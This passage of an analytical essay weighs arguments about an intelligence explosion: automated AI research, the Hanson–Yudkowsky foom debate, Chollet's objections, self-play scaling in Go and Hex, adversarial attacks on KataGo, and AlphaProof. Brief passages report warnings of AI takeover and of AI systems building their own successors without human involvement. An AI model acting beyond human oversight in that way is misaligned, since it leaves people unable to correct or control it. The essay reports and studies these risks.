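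By 2026 Hinton's argument also drew on the automation of AI research. On 28 September, more than twenty researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic were among them, all writing in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close*. They describe recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, with AI systems serving as extra researchers.

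Copying also matters, because a laboratory with one AI system that can do expert-level AI research can run as many copies as its hardware allows. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much of it as today's systems do. Leading companies now employ thousands. The researchers describe the evidence for an intelligence explosion as preliminary and sometimes mixed, and conclude only that one is possible.

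In interviews that autumn, Hinton gave very short timelines, mostly as deadlines for governments. After a closed briefing at the US Capitol on 16 September, he said there was "a year, perhaps" to set limits (Fourlis, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, 2026). Three weeks later, he said there were one or two years to prepare if models kept improving quickly and AI began to help develop the next generation (Huxiu, *Hinton最新访谈*, 2026).

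In November he told an audience in Toronto that superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, was closer than he had ever believed. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, does not report him giving a date for it. The "three-year" warning in that article's headline was about the risk of an AI takeover and came from Paul Christiano, who spoke after him. The same month, Hinton told Channel 4 News that AI systems were close to developing their own successors without human intervention, according to a paraphrase by Kennedy (2026) in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*. Recursive self-improvement does not require that much autonomy.

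### Patel: AI research resembles the mathematics that AI can already do

Patel interviews AI researchers on his podcast. For a year and a half he had been one of the better-known people arguing that models were less useful at work because they lacked basic learning abilities. Early in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. By 13 November, when he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible.

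He says that he changed his mind over about three months, while debating the question with others and watching AI's progress in mathematics. By his account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely solve any problems from a school competition in 2024, and could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026 they began solving open problems left by Paul Erdős, some of which may have stayed open only because nobody had tried them. Then, in 88 hours, a model solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a small set of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. He had already discussed what such progress implies for automated AI research in his September podcast episode, *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026).

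The argument in the essay has roughly these steps:

1. AI can now solve very hard problems, provided that they are well defined and something can check the answer.
2. AI research contains many problems of this kind.
3. So AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months.
4. Those systems will compress many years of progress into one.
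5. Better AI methods help with almost every subject, so AI will soon afterwards match the best human experts in every field.

The argument depends most on its second step, which Patel defends by comparing the aims of the two fields. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI was starting to automate proof but showed very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also thinks that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians care about many conjectures mainly because trying to prove them may lead to new theory. An AI laboratory mostly wants to know whether a change makes a model better or cheaper to train, and will use one that works even if nobody can explain it. Patiently trying thousands of modest ideas would therefore be worth much more in AI than in mathematics.

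His example is the transformer, the network design that most language models now use. Researchers published it in 2017, but they already knew its central mechanism, attention, as a way to carry information across long sequences. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, AI systems that read everything and never tire might find other combinations that people have overlooked. But it is easier to see in hindsight which known ideas belonged together. A researcher in 2015 would have had to test a great many other combinations, most of them useless. Patel's argument therefore depends as much on cheap, fast tests as on persistence.

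Readers raised this problem with Patel. Cindy Wu wrote that a researcher could raise a score, but that most of the work in building general AI lies in choosing a meaningful measure that a model cannot cheat. Patel answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures already exist. One is how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, which the first and largest stage of training tries to improve. He also suggested testing how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, and whether a model trained on nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

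Wu also argued that AI needs good data, which somebody has to produce. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, had compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter it and generate it artificially. Patel takes this to mean that AI systems skilled in machine learning could do the same work without experts from other fields.

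These answers show that AI research has many usable checkers, though they are less decisive than a proof checker because a change that improves a small model may not improve a large one. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but Chan and colleagues consider it unsettled how far small experiments can replace large ones. If researchers cannot extrapolate much further, every good idea will need a large-scale test, and a million tireless researchers will spend much of their time waiting for computers.

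The last step is also open to dispute. Patel points out that researchers first built the transformer for translation and later used it for text and images, and that methods developed on school mathematics and simple coding spread to many other tasks. But he also says that GPT-6, which can solve Millennium Prize problems, cannot do his video editor's job. It is far better than GPT-3 at nearly everything but still worse than people at most jobs. He replies that automated research would, within a single year, produce a jump as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-6. On that view, today's gaps matter only if they would remain after such a jump.

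Patel also cites evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, including an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluation organisation METR. Chan and colleagues explain that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. AlphaGo Zero learned in the same way, using the rules of Go to check its results, but the newer models were first trained on a large part of what people have written.

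### Where each argument fits in the chain

Yudkowsky's argument supports the claim that learning without human data works. It also supports the claim that surprises can come early, since machine performance in a field can go from hopeless to superhuman in two years without machines helping with the research. The argument assumes that what happened in Go can happen elsewhere. His answer to the closed-system objection makes the opposite view seem less secure, but it is not evidence about anything outside Go.

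Hinton's argument about copies gives a reason why machines might learn quickly in any subject, not only games, but it does not support the claim that they can do so without human data. It also assumes that a machine that knows more will be better at improving AI, which Hinton, Chan and others argue separately in their paper.

Patel's argument is most relevant to whether learning by trial works beyond games and whether the gains feed back into AI research. His date of 2030 also requires the feedback to more than offset the rising difficulty of further progress. Results in mathematics cannot test this requirement, because solving one conjecture does little to make a model better at solving the next. AI research might differ, since a successful result can be used directly in the next model.

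## The case that Go says little about general intelligence

Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero holds only if success at Go is a fair guide to success at other tasks. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied that computers have long excelled at single tasks, and that one more such success has little bearing on general intelligence. Later in 2017 François Chollet, who created the neural-network software library Keras, argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible because intelligence does not work the way the idea requires.

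### Hanson's reply: one more tool

Hanson began with sorting algorithms and linear regression, two tools that nobody finds alarming. A computer sorts a list far better than a person can. Linear regression, which predicts one quantity from others, beats human judgement in many subjects and needs little more than one standard calculation. Both tools have simple designs and many uses. Programmers had collected many such tools over the decades, but together they had not produced anything close to a machine with the full range of human abilities.

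Hanson thought this was because few problems can be solved with a single tool. Programmers usually combine many simple ones, and the main difficulty is managing the combination. He expected the same of any system that could do most of the tasks in the economy, and thought its overall design would matter less than its many details. AlphaGo Zero was, or contained, a new simple tool of this kind. He praised its developers and expected more such tools, but doubted that this was the last one needed, or even close to it.

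This answer rejects the first step of Yudkowsky's argument, that AlphaGo Zero should have been weak if Hanson were right. Hanson said that design can matter a lot in a simple tool with one job, and denied only that it would be decisive in a broad system. A Go program cannot test that claim.

Several readers objected that such a surprising result must count for something. Hanson compared it to a big terrorist attack, which is some evidence that attacks are becoming more common. But each quiet day before the attack was slight evidence of the opposite, so the whole record may show no change. Suppose one theory gives a 20 per cent chance of discovering a powerful new tool each year, and a rival gives 30 per cent. A year with a discovery favors the rival by 1.5 to 1. But if four years without a discovery came first, the five-year record has a probability of 8.2 per cent on the first theory and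 7.2 per cent on the rival, so it slightly favors the first.

The comparison works only if AlphaGo Zero was an ordinary discovery of its kind, and readers gave two reasons to doubt that. First, earlier game programs were complicated combinations of parts, and AlphaGo Zero did away with much of that complexity. Second, similar neural networks had already succeeded at image recognition and Atari games, so one reader counted Go as a third or fourth case in a pattern.

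When another reader asked what evidence would persuade people who agreed with Hanson, someone who leaned towards his view named either a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform or a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. The GPT models later provided some evidence of the second kind. Kokotajlo, commenting on the MIRI post that compared them with AlphaGo Zero, saw no sign of diminishing returns as they grew. Language models deal with many subjects, so Hanson could not dismiss them as single-purpose tools.

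How much they count against Hanson depends on what complexity means. One of his readers pointed out that an untrained Go network and the same network after millions of games are different objects. Likewise, the design of a GPT model is simple, but the trained model contains billions of numbers fitted to an enormous amount of human writing. If the weights can hold the mass of detail Hanson had in mind, he was right that a broad system needs it, but wrong to expect programmers to have to add it piece by piece.

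His remarks on timing have held up worst. He wrote that progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. The average of earlier decades was a poor guide to the next nine years, in which AI went from board games to a Millennium Prize problem and improved in many other fields.

### A dispute about where, more than when

Hanson's main concern was "foom", a sudden rise in the intelligence of one AI system as it improves itself, rather than the date. He and Yudkowsky had been arguing about foom since 2008, and their exchange fills most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected the rise to take weeks or hours and to leave the system far more intelligent than anything else. Hanson agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the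 world combined across a range of tasks as wide as the world economy.

Hanson had explained his doubts after an earlier Go success by comparing firms with nations. A firm can do well with a small, secretive team because a single clever idea sometimes transforms a product. A nation combines the work of many teams, so single ideas matter much less to it, and it would lose heavily by closing its borders to ideas from elsewhere. Hanson thought a Go program had the scope of a product, while general AI would have a scope closer to a nation's. He asked believers in foom to collect data showing that some kinds of AI software advance in bigger jumps than other software. He put the chance of a local foom above zero but thought the idea received too much attention.

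Someone could accept all of this and still expect the technological singularity soon. If thousands of companies improved AI by building on one another's advances, progress could become too fast for people to follow even if no single system took the lead. Hanson's case about firms and nations is therefore more about who would control the machines, and whether a warning period would come first, than about when the singularity would happen.

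### What Go has that the world lacks

Within days, commenters on both sides of the debate made Hanson's general point more specific by listing what made Go easy to learn. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called Go both a very hard problem and a strangely easy one. It is hard because a player has so many reasonable moves, and easy for the reasons in this table.

| Feature of Go | How it helps a program learn | How the world differs |
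|---|---|---|
| Exact rules and a fixed set of moves | The program can consider every legal move | Nobody can list all the actions open to a scientist or a company |
| Full information and no chance | The board shows everything, and a move always has the same effect | Rivals hide their plans, and the same treatment cures one patient and fails another |
| A perfect simulator that costs almost nothing | The program can play millions of games in days | Even single atoms are hard to simulate accurately, and a drug trial can take years |
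| A clear winner | The rules check every finished game at once | People may wait decades to learn whether a policy worked, and then disagree |

Hidden information also makes self-play harder. Mowshowitz observed that a Go program can safely play as if its opponent were an expert. This is not safe in a game such as poker, where a program trained only against itself might be vulnerable to strategies it had stopped using.

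Go also makes it easy to tell which decisions were good, because tree search can correct the network at every move. Patel contrasts this with language models in his introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview about rebuilding AlphaGo with modern tools. Training a language model on whether its final answer was right requires working out which of the 100,000 or more tokens (words and word fragments) it wrote made the answer right or wrong.

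People can easily misjudge which features matter. Mowshowitz expected the method to work for chess almost unchanged. Another commenter doubted it, because a chess program can learn a lot about who is ahead by simply counting the pieces, and fast conventional search makes good use of that. Within two months AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish. The doubter then estimated, very roughly, that AlphaZero had used 5,000 times as much processing power, perhaps enough to account for its lead. Either way, chess has every feature in the table, so the result could not show what happens when one of them is missing. MuZero later planned without a ready-made simulator, but it still learned from games that had clear scores and took little computation to play.

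Yudkowsky answered lists of this kind in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He wrote that human civilisation taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play", since no aliens were there to teach it. He saw no sharp line between the problem AlphaGo Zero solved and the wider one people solve. If a program could surpass all human knowledge of Go, a more general one might surpass the human grasp of how to reason or conduct research.

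The comparison shows that learning without a teacher is possible outside games. It gives less support to the idea that such learning can be quick, because civilisation learned through trials in the real world, which took time. A faster mind could choose better experiments and learn more from each, but it could not make a crop ripen sooner. AI research falls between farming and Go, since its experiments run on computers but the large ones are slow and expensive.

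### Chollet: no intelligence without a situation

Chollet's essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, criticizes a version of Good's argument in which a "seed AI", slightly better than people at solving problems, starts an intelligence explosion. He believed that this version treats intelligence as something inside a brain that an engineer could increase without changing anything else.

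Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. In his view, every known intelligent system is specialised, whether for playing Go, being an octopus or being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days.

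Yudkowsky's reply was that the theorem averages over worlds with no patterns in them, whereas the real world is full of patterns. He illustrated this with coins. One rule always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Another, known as Laplace's rule, learns from the M heads and N tails seen so far:

chance of heads next = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

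If a coin has landed heads 7 times in 100, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 8 ÷ 102, or about 8 per cent, while the fixed rule still gives 73 per cent. A person is more general still, and would notice if a coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails, a pattern Laplace's rule cannot detect. None of these methods works in every conceivable world, but in a world with patterns some work far more widely than others. He added that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot. The theorem therefore gives Chollet's case little support, though a Go program is still one of the narrower methods.

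Chollet's argument about culture is harder to dismiss. He wrote that children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence, and that a clever person born 10,000 years ago would have had few of today's opportunities to use their intelligence. In AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he says that Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time, while many equally gifted people never meet such a problem. On this view, it takes a whole civilisation to build a superhuman AI, and that AI could not build its successor alone, just as a person could not.

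In a comment on the MIRI post, Peter McCluskey cited Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. The book reports that three-year-old children score slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of tests resembling IQ tests, and do better only at learning from others. If so, much of the human advantage comes from absorbing what other people know.

Yudkowsky thought that Chollet's argument would also rule out things that have happened. The cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but nobody could have concluded from this that humans would not. Nobody could have predicted AlphaGo Zero from the best human players either, since no person could reinvent Go alone and then beat the masters. He also gave an example of one mind outdoing many. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who had agreed on their moves in an online forum with help from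 four strong players.

These examples show that machines need not share human limits, but not that a machine could do without what civilisation has collected. It may not have to, because a machine that has read most of what people have written already has much of the culture that Chollet describes, and AI systems working inside a laboratory also have its computers and colleagues. His argument is strong against a program working alone, but much weaker against a self-improvement loop that includes the whole laboratory.

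### Does science show that feedback loops fizzle out?

Of Chollet's arguments, the one about recursive self-improvement bears most directly on an early singularity. He accepts that recursive self-improvement is real. Science improves itself, because discoveries lead to computers and instruments that speed up further discovery, but its progress does not explode. In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he says that science uses exponentially more people, money and computing power while its output grows only linearly.

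Chollet measures scientific output using work by the physicist Michael Nielsen, in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries from the past century or so. If science were speeding up, the total significance of discoveries should be higher in later decades. Chollet describes the graph of this total as flat in physics, biology and medicine. He attributes this to friction: the easy discoveries go first, newcomers have more to learn, researchers spend more time coordinating, and experiments become more expensive. Relieving one bottleneck exposes another. He calls this an intuition and says he is not offering a proof.

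Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, agreed with parts of the essay but thought that scientific progress had been accelerating, because each advance supplies tools for the next. Yudkowsky accepted that recent scientific progress had looked roughly steady, but blamed human institutions. He also objected to Chollet's more general claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice, pointing out that the world economy has done so for a long time.

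The economic example refutes the general claim, but exponential growth at a few per cent a year is far from an explosion. Expert ratings are not decisive either, because judges may not see the importance of recent work, and an average discovery may be a poor measure of a field in which one result, such as a cheaper way to train AI, helps produce the next. The flat graph does give a reason to expect AI research to get harder too, but it cannot show whether millions of added AI researchers would overcome that difficulty, because science has never received so much help so quickly. People still disagree on the question, and Naam (2026) takes the sceptical side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

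Chollet himself now expects human-level AI quite soon. He discussed his plans in March 2026 on Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026). According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of the interview, he thinks such AI could arrive by 2030 and might need fewer than 10,000 lines of code, along with a large store of knowledge. His laboratory is looking for short symbolic programs that explain data, instead of adjusting the weights of huge networks. He gives this approach a 10 to 15 per cent chance of success. He also wants systems that keep improving without human involvement.

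That date is consistent with his essay, which denied an intelligence explosion but allowed that civilisation might eventually build superhuman AI. Doubts about an explosion are therefore compatible with short timelines. If he is right about the 10,000 lines, Hanson was wrong about the need for complicated software, but not about the need for knowledge.

Chollet still separates skill from intelligence. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. His latest test, ARC-AGI-3, removes several of the advantages that Go offers. It puts an AI system in an unfamiliar small video game without instructions, so the system must work out the rules and the goal for itself. The test counts the system's actions and compares them with the hundreds or thousands that people need.

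### How the debaters' predictions turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review, covers about 700 pages of Hanson and Yudkowsky's writing and debate from 2008 to 2013. Its author looked for predictions that they had made more than once and that later events could test, then asked whose followers would have been more surprised by each outcome.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better |
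|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can different AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will improvements in one AI project help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
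| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Can a good design make accumulated human knowledge unimportant? | Largely | No | Unclear |
| Will simple designs work across many subjects? | Yes, by his later account | No, by Yudkowsky's account | Unclear |

The review gives Hanson a slight lead overall, though the result ranges from a draw to a clear win depending on how the questions are weighted. The score involves a lot of judgement, since the author chose the questions and admits to skimming parts of the debate. Commenters reached the opposite verdict on some questions. One denied that language models can easily exchange knowledge, and another gave Hanson the question about human knowledge because the most useful systems rely so heavily on imitating people.

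AlphaGo Zero was supposed to help settle the two unclear questions. On human knowledge, the author counted the program as some evidence for Yudkowsky, but thought GPT-4 was evidence against him and might matter more, because it was far more general and had learned from a large share of human writing. On simple designs, Yudkowsky recalled arguing that people can design cars without a part of the brain evolved for car design. The author searched the debate for the relevant words but could not find this argument.

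The role of computing power matters for timing, because a program could improve overnight if it needed only better algorithms, but not if it had to wait for more chips. According to one commenter, algorithms for a standard image-recognition task became 44 times as efficient between 2012 and 2020, while the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold. Algorithms therefore contributed about five and a half doublings and hardware at least thirteen. These figures cover only that period, and another commenter expected algorithms to become more important afterwards.

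Some years after the exchange over AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky wrote that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own view was. Simple systems had begun to generalise and had improved quickly with more computing power, without the self-improvement he had once thought necessary. This removes one obstacle to early superhuman AI, but it also made him find it more plausible that AI could remain for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence before any foom began.

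## Whether self-play keeps improving: plateaus, costs and blind spots

Progress in Go programs that teach themselves has slowed unless people supplied larger networks and more computing power, although popular accounts of AlphaGo Zero often suggest that such a program will improve for as long as it keeps playing. After years of self-play, the strongest public Go program still made a mistake that beginners avoid.

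### Fast gains, then slow ones

In the first half of its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero climbed from random play to AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739. On the way it passed Crazy Stone, a leading program from before AlphaGo, rated about 1,900 on a chart by Silver and Hassabis. The second half added only about 760 points. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) puts the final rating at about 4,500, based on DeepMind's graph.

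The 40-day program ended about 700 points higher, but it also had a deeper network and played six times as many games. If the deeper network took twice as much computation to run, its training took about twelve times as much in total. Because both changes were made at once, the ratings cannot show what longer training alone would have added.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns in much the same way, moved to larger networks in stages. Its developer, Wu, started with a small network, which takes little compute to run but can learn less of what the search discovers. He trained a larger network alongside it on the same games and switched once the larger one predicted them equally well. In a 19-day run he switched three times, after roughly 18 hours, 42 hours and seven and a half days.

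### What ten times the computing power buys

Training hundreds of Go programs to compare them is too expensive for anyone. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex instead, in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The rules are the same on any size of board, so Jones could make the game harder by enlarging the board.

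Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 versions at different points in training and rated them by playing them against one another. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly at these board sizes, so he could set perfect play at zero and measure how far below it each version fell.

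Every training run followed an S-shaped curve. The network played randomly at first, improved quickly, then levelled off. Jones then took the best rating that any network had reached for each amount of computing power. Between near-random play and perfect play, those best ratings fit a simple formula:

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × n − 4,400

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and n is the width of the board. On a 9 by 9 board, 10¹⁵ operations give a rating of −620, so a perfect player would be a 35 to 1 favorite. Ten times as many operations raise the rating to −110, and slightly more training produces perfect play.

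This formula explains why a learning curve can flatten even when nothing has gone wrong. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 510 points, going from one day of training to ten adds as much as going from ten days to a hundred, so progress appears to level off on a graph plotted by days. A stronger program does give itself better games to learn from, but in Hex this did not make ratings climb faster than the formula allows. Jones had wondered whether he would see sudden jumps, as if a network had hit on a key insight, but he found none.

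Whether these returns are diminishing depends on how strength is measured. Elo is logarithmic, so 510 extra points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by about 19. Measured by odds, strength grew slightly faster than computing power. Jones noticed that a program with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two-thirds of the time, and compared this with a toy model that he credits to Paul Christiano. In the model, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent has a two-thirds chance of winning, as if training gave a program a bigger pool of strategies to pick from.

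Perfect play is the upper limit on either scale, and each extra row and column multiplied the computing power needed to reach it by seven. Jones's fastest network took just under three hours to come close to perfect play on a 9 by 9 board, using one graphics card. If the sevenfold growth continued, an 11 by 11 board would take about six days and a 19 by 19 board nearly 100,000 years. The last figure is an extrapolation far beyond the boards he tested, but it may help explain why the best Go programs, which play on 19 by 19 boards, are still some way from perfect play.

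Jones also measured how far training can replace search. For every tenfold increase in training, a program could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search. A program that needed 150 simulations per move could then manage with ten, though the number can't fall below one. He had expected search to need much less compute than training, since search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position. For a program that will play many games, extra training may be the better use of compute, because it is done once, while search is repeated at every move.

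Similar patterns appear in other small games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and Pentago and found almost the same rates of improvement in both. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out, this regularity lets researchers predict which size of network will play best for a given amount of computing power. Improvement through self-play therefore looks more like a predictable result of adding computing power than a runaway process, at least in games with fixed rules.

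### A weak player that beats KataGo

All these ratings rest on the assumption that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will beat C. Wang and colleagues found a counterexample by training an opponent they called an adversary, which beat KataGo almost every time but lost to beginners.

The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but could not see or change its weights. Their adversary started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Since a random player would lose every game to a strong one, the researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to later ones as the adversary began winning. Finally, they let KataGo search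 more and more deeply.

The first adversary won by inducing KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then altered KataGo to forbid early passes and trained a second adversary against it, using about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's own training had. The second adversary won all 1,048 games against the altered KataGo without search. It also won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against the ordinary version with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any person. Even with ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

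To win, the adversary first makes a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group with a closed ring of its own stones, and the adversary then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring. Someone who had played Go for a few months could have seen the danger and saved the stones.

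Wu suspects that the network miscounts a group's liberties, the empty points next to its stones that it needs to survive. He thinks that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone, and that in a ring it counts the same liberties several times as the information circulates, which makes the group look very safe. Wang and colleagues found evidence that the ring itself matters. When they broke it by changing one or two stones, without affecting who was winning or the best move, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically.

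By 2023 a person could beat KataGo too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server. He also won after giving it nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Another author, a novice, beat the adversary comfortably.

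### Why KataGo's own games did not expose the mistake

Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo had played tens of millions of training games without reaching one. One likely reason is that a program and its copy make the same misjudgement. If both evaluate the ring as safe, neither will tend to attack it, so the game ends without a capture and training can't correct the error from the result. Such rings are also rare in normal play.

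In December 2022, Wu set 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions in which the attack was already under way. Within months, the original adversary was losing every game against an updated KataGo that used search. The researchers then trained their adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the updated program at 4,096 simulations.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair after it had run for longer, along with two of their own. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each repaired program.

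| Repair | Simulations per move by the repaired program | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, after 17 months | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same nine rounds, against a different adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the repairs stopped adversaries from beating KataGo, although the first two made it harder to beat. The adversary that won 81 per cent of its games at 512 simulations won only 4 per cent at 4,096. The nine rounds also made the program weaker in ordinary play, and it lost 66 per cent of its games to the version it had started from.

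The transformer result makes the old network design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration, but they do not rule out a more general weakness of neural networks. Training against a varied population of opponents might work better, though they did not test this.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had described two possibilities. KataGo might have nearly the right concepts, with one or two bugs that extra training could remove, or there might always be a new exploit to find, no matter how many were fixed. The later experiments fit neither fully. New adversaries kept winning, but mostly with variations on the ring, which look alike to a person but which KataGo evidently does not treat alike. One adversary won differently, by getting KataGo to give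 away two stones for no reason, and beat a December 2023 version this way in 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations.

A full repair may be possible. KataGo needed little computing power to learn to resist each known attack, while finding new attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding attacks might let a program train against enough of them to become safe.

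### How much the blind spots matter

In ordinary play, these programs easily beat professionals. ELF OpenGo, another program trained by self-play, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and KataGo is stronger still. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before the attack appeared, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness in that time. These results count against the title of the LessWrong post, which implies that a program is not superhuman if strong human players can beat it.

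KataGo is far better than people on average but worse than a beginner in certain positions, and a single Elo rating cannot measure both. Average performance matters a lot for the claim that self-taught machines could speed up research, because a laboratory can discard a bad idea once an experiment fails. Blind spots matter more where nothing catches the error in time. They also weaken the idea that a machine can find all its mistakes by practising alone. KataGo needed an opponent trying to exploit it to reveal its mistakes, although that opponent could be another program.

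We can infer less about recursive self-improvement from the plateaus, because they are limits on skill at a fixed game under a fixed learning method. Only people improved the learning methods of KataGo and AlphaGo Zero. Wu's changes let KataGo overtake ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computing power, 1.4 years of work for one graphics processor instead of 74.

One of Wu's changes gave KataGo more game results to learn from. Each game yields many positions for learning to choose moves but only one win or loss for learning to judge positions. Wu had KataGo search thoroughly on about a quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, so that it finished more games in the same time. He also trained the network to predict which player would end up owning each point on the board. The final ownership of each point shows where the network's predictions were wrong, which a win or loss alone does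 not. Wu found these improvements by working out what was holding the training back, a problem that never came up in KataGo's games.

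## Whether learning by trial works outside games

To learn as AlphaGo Zero did, a machine in another field needs attempts that take little time and money, a reliable way to check them, and some successes among them. Even random play at Go usually produces a winner, but a program that types random symbols will practically never prove a theorem, and it learns nothing if every attempt fails.

Fields differ most in their checkers, and even a good checker can miss something.

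| Field | What checks an attempt | What the checker can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics written as computer code | A proof checker | Whether the theorem is the one people had in mind |
| Mathematics with a known final answer | Comparison with the answer | Bad reasoning that happens to reach it |
| Programming | Running the program on tests | Faults that no test covers |
| Laboratory science | An experiment, often slow and expensive | Effects that appear only later or elsewhere |
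| Essays, ethics and strategy | The opinion of a person or another model | Flaws that the judge does not notice |

As TechSpot notes, AI companies have concentrated on mathematics and code, where a pass or a fail is clear.

### AlphaProof: a proof as a game

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from fixed logical rules, so it can accept or reject a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. DeepMind used Lean as the checker for AlphaProof, which adapts AlphaZero's method to proofs. The position is the list of statements that AlphaProof still has to prove. A move is a line of Lean that simplifies or splits one of them, and AlphaProof wins when none are left. As in Go, a network suggests moves, a tree search tries them out, and training adjusts the network to favour the moves that worked.

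The first difficulty was a shortage of problems, because translating mathematics into Lean by hand takes a long time. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems, from middle-school exercises to Olympiad questions. AlphaProof practised on about 80 million formal problems. A bad translation does little harm, since it is still a precise statement the program can try to prove or disprove.

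AlphaProof still had no successes to learn from on the hardest problems. For each of these, it generated many variants and trained only on those and the original. By proving the easier variants, it learned techniques it could then use on the original.

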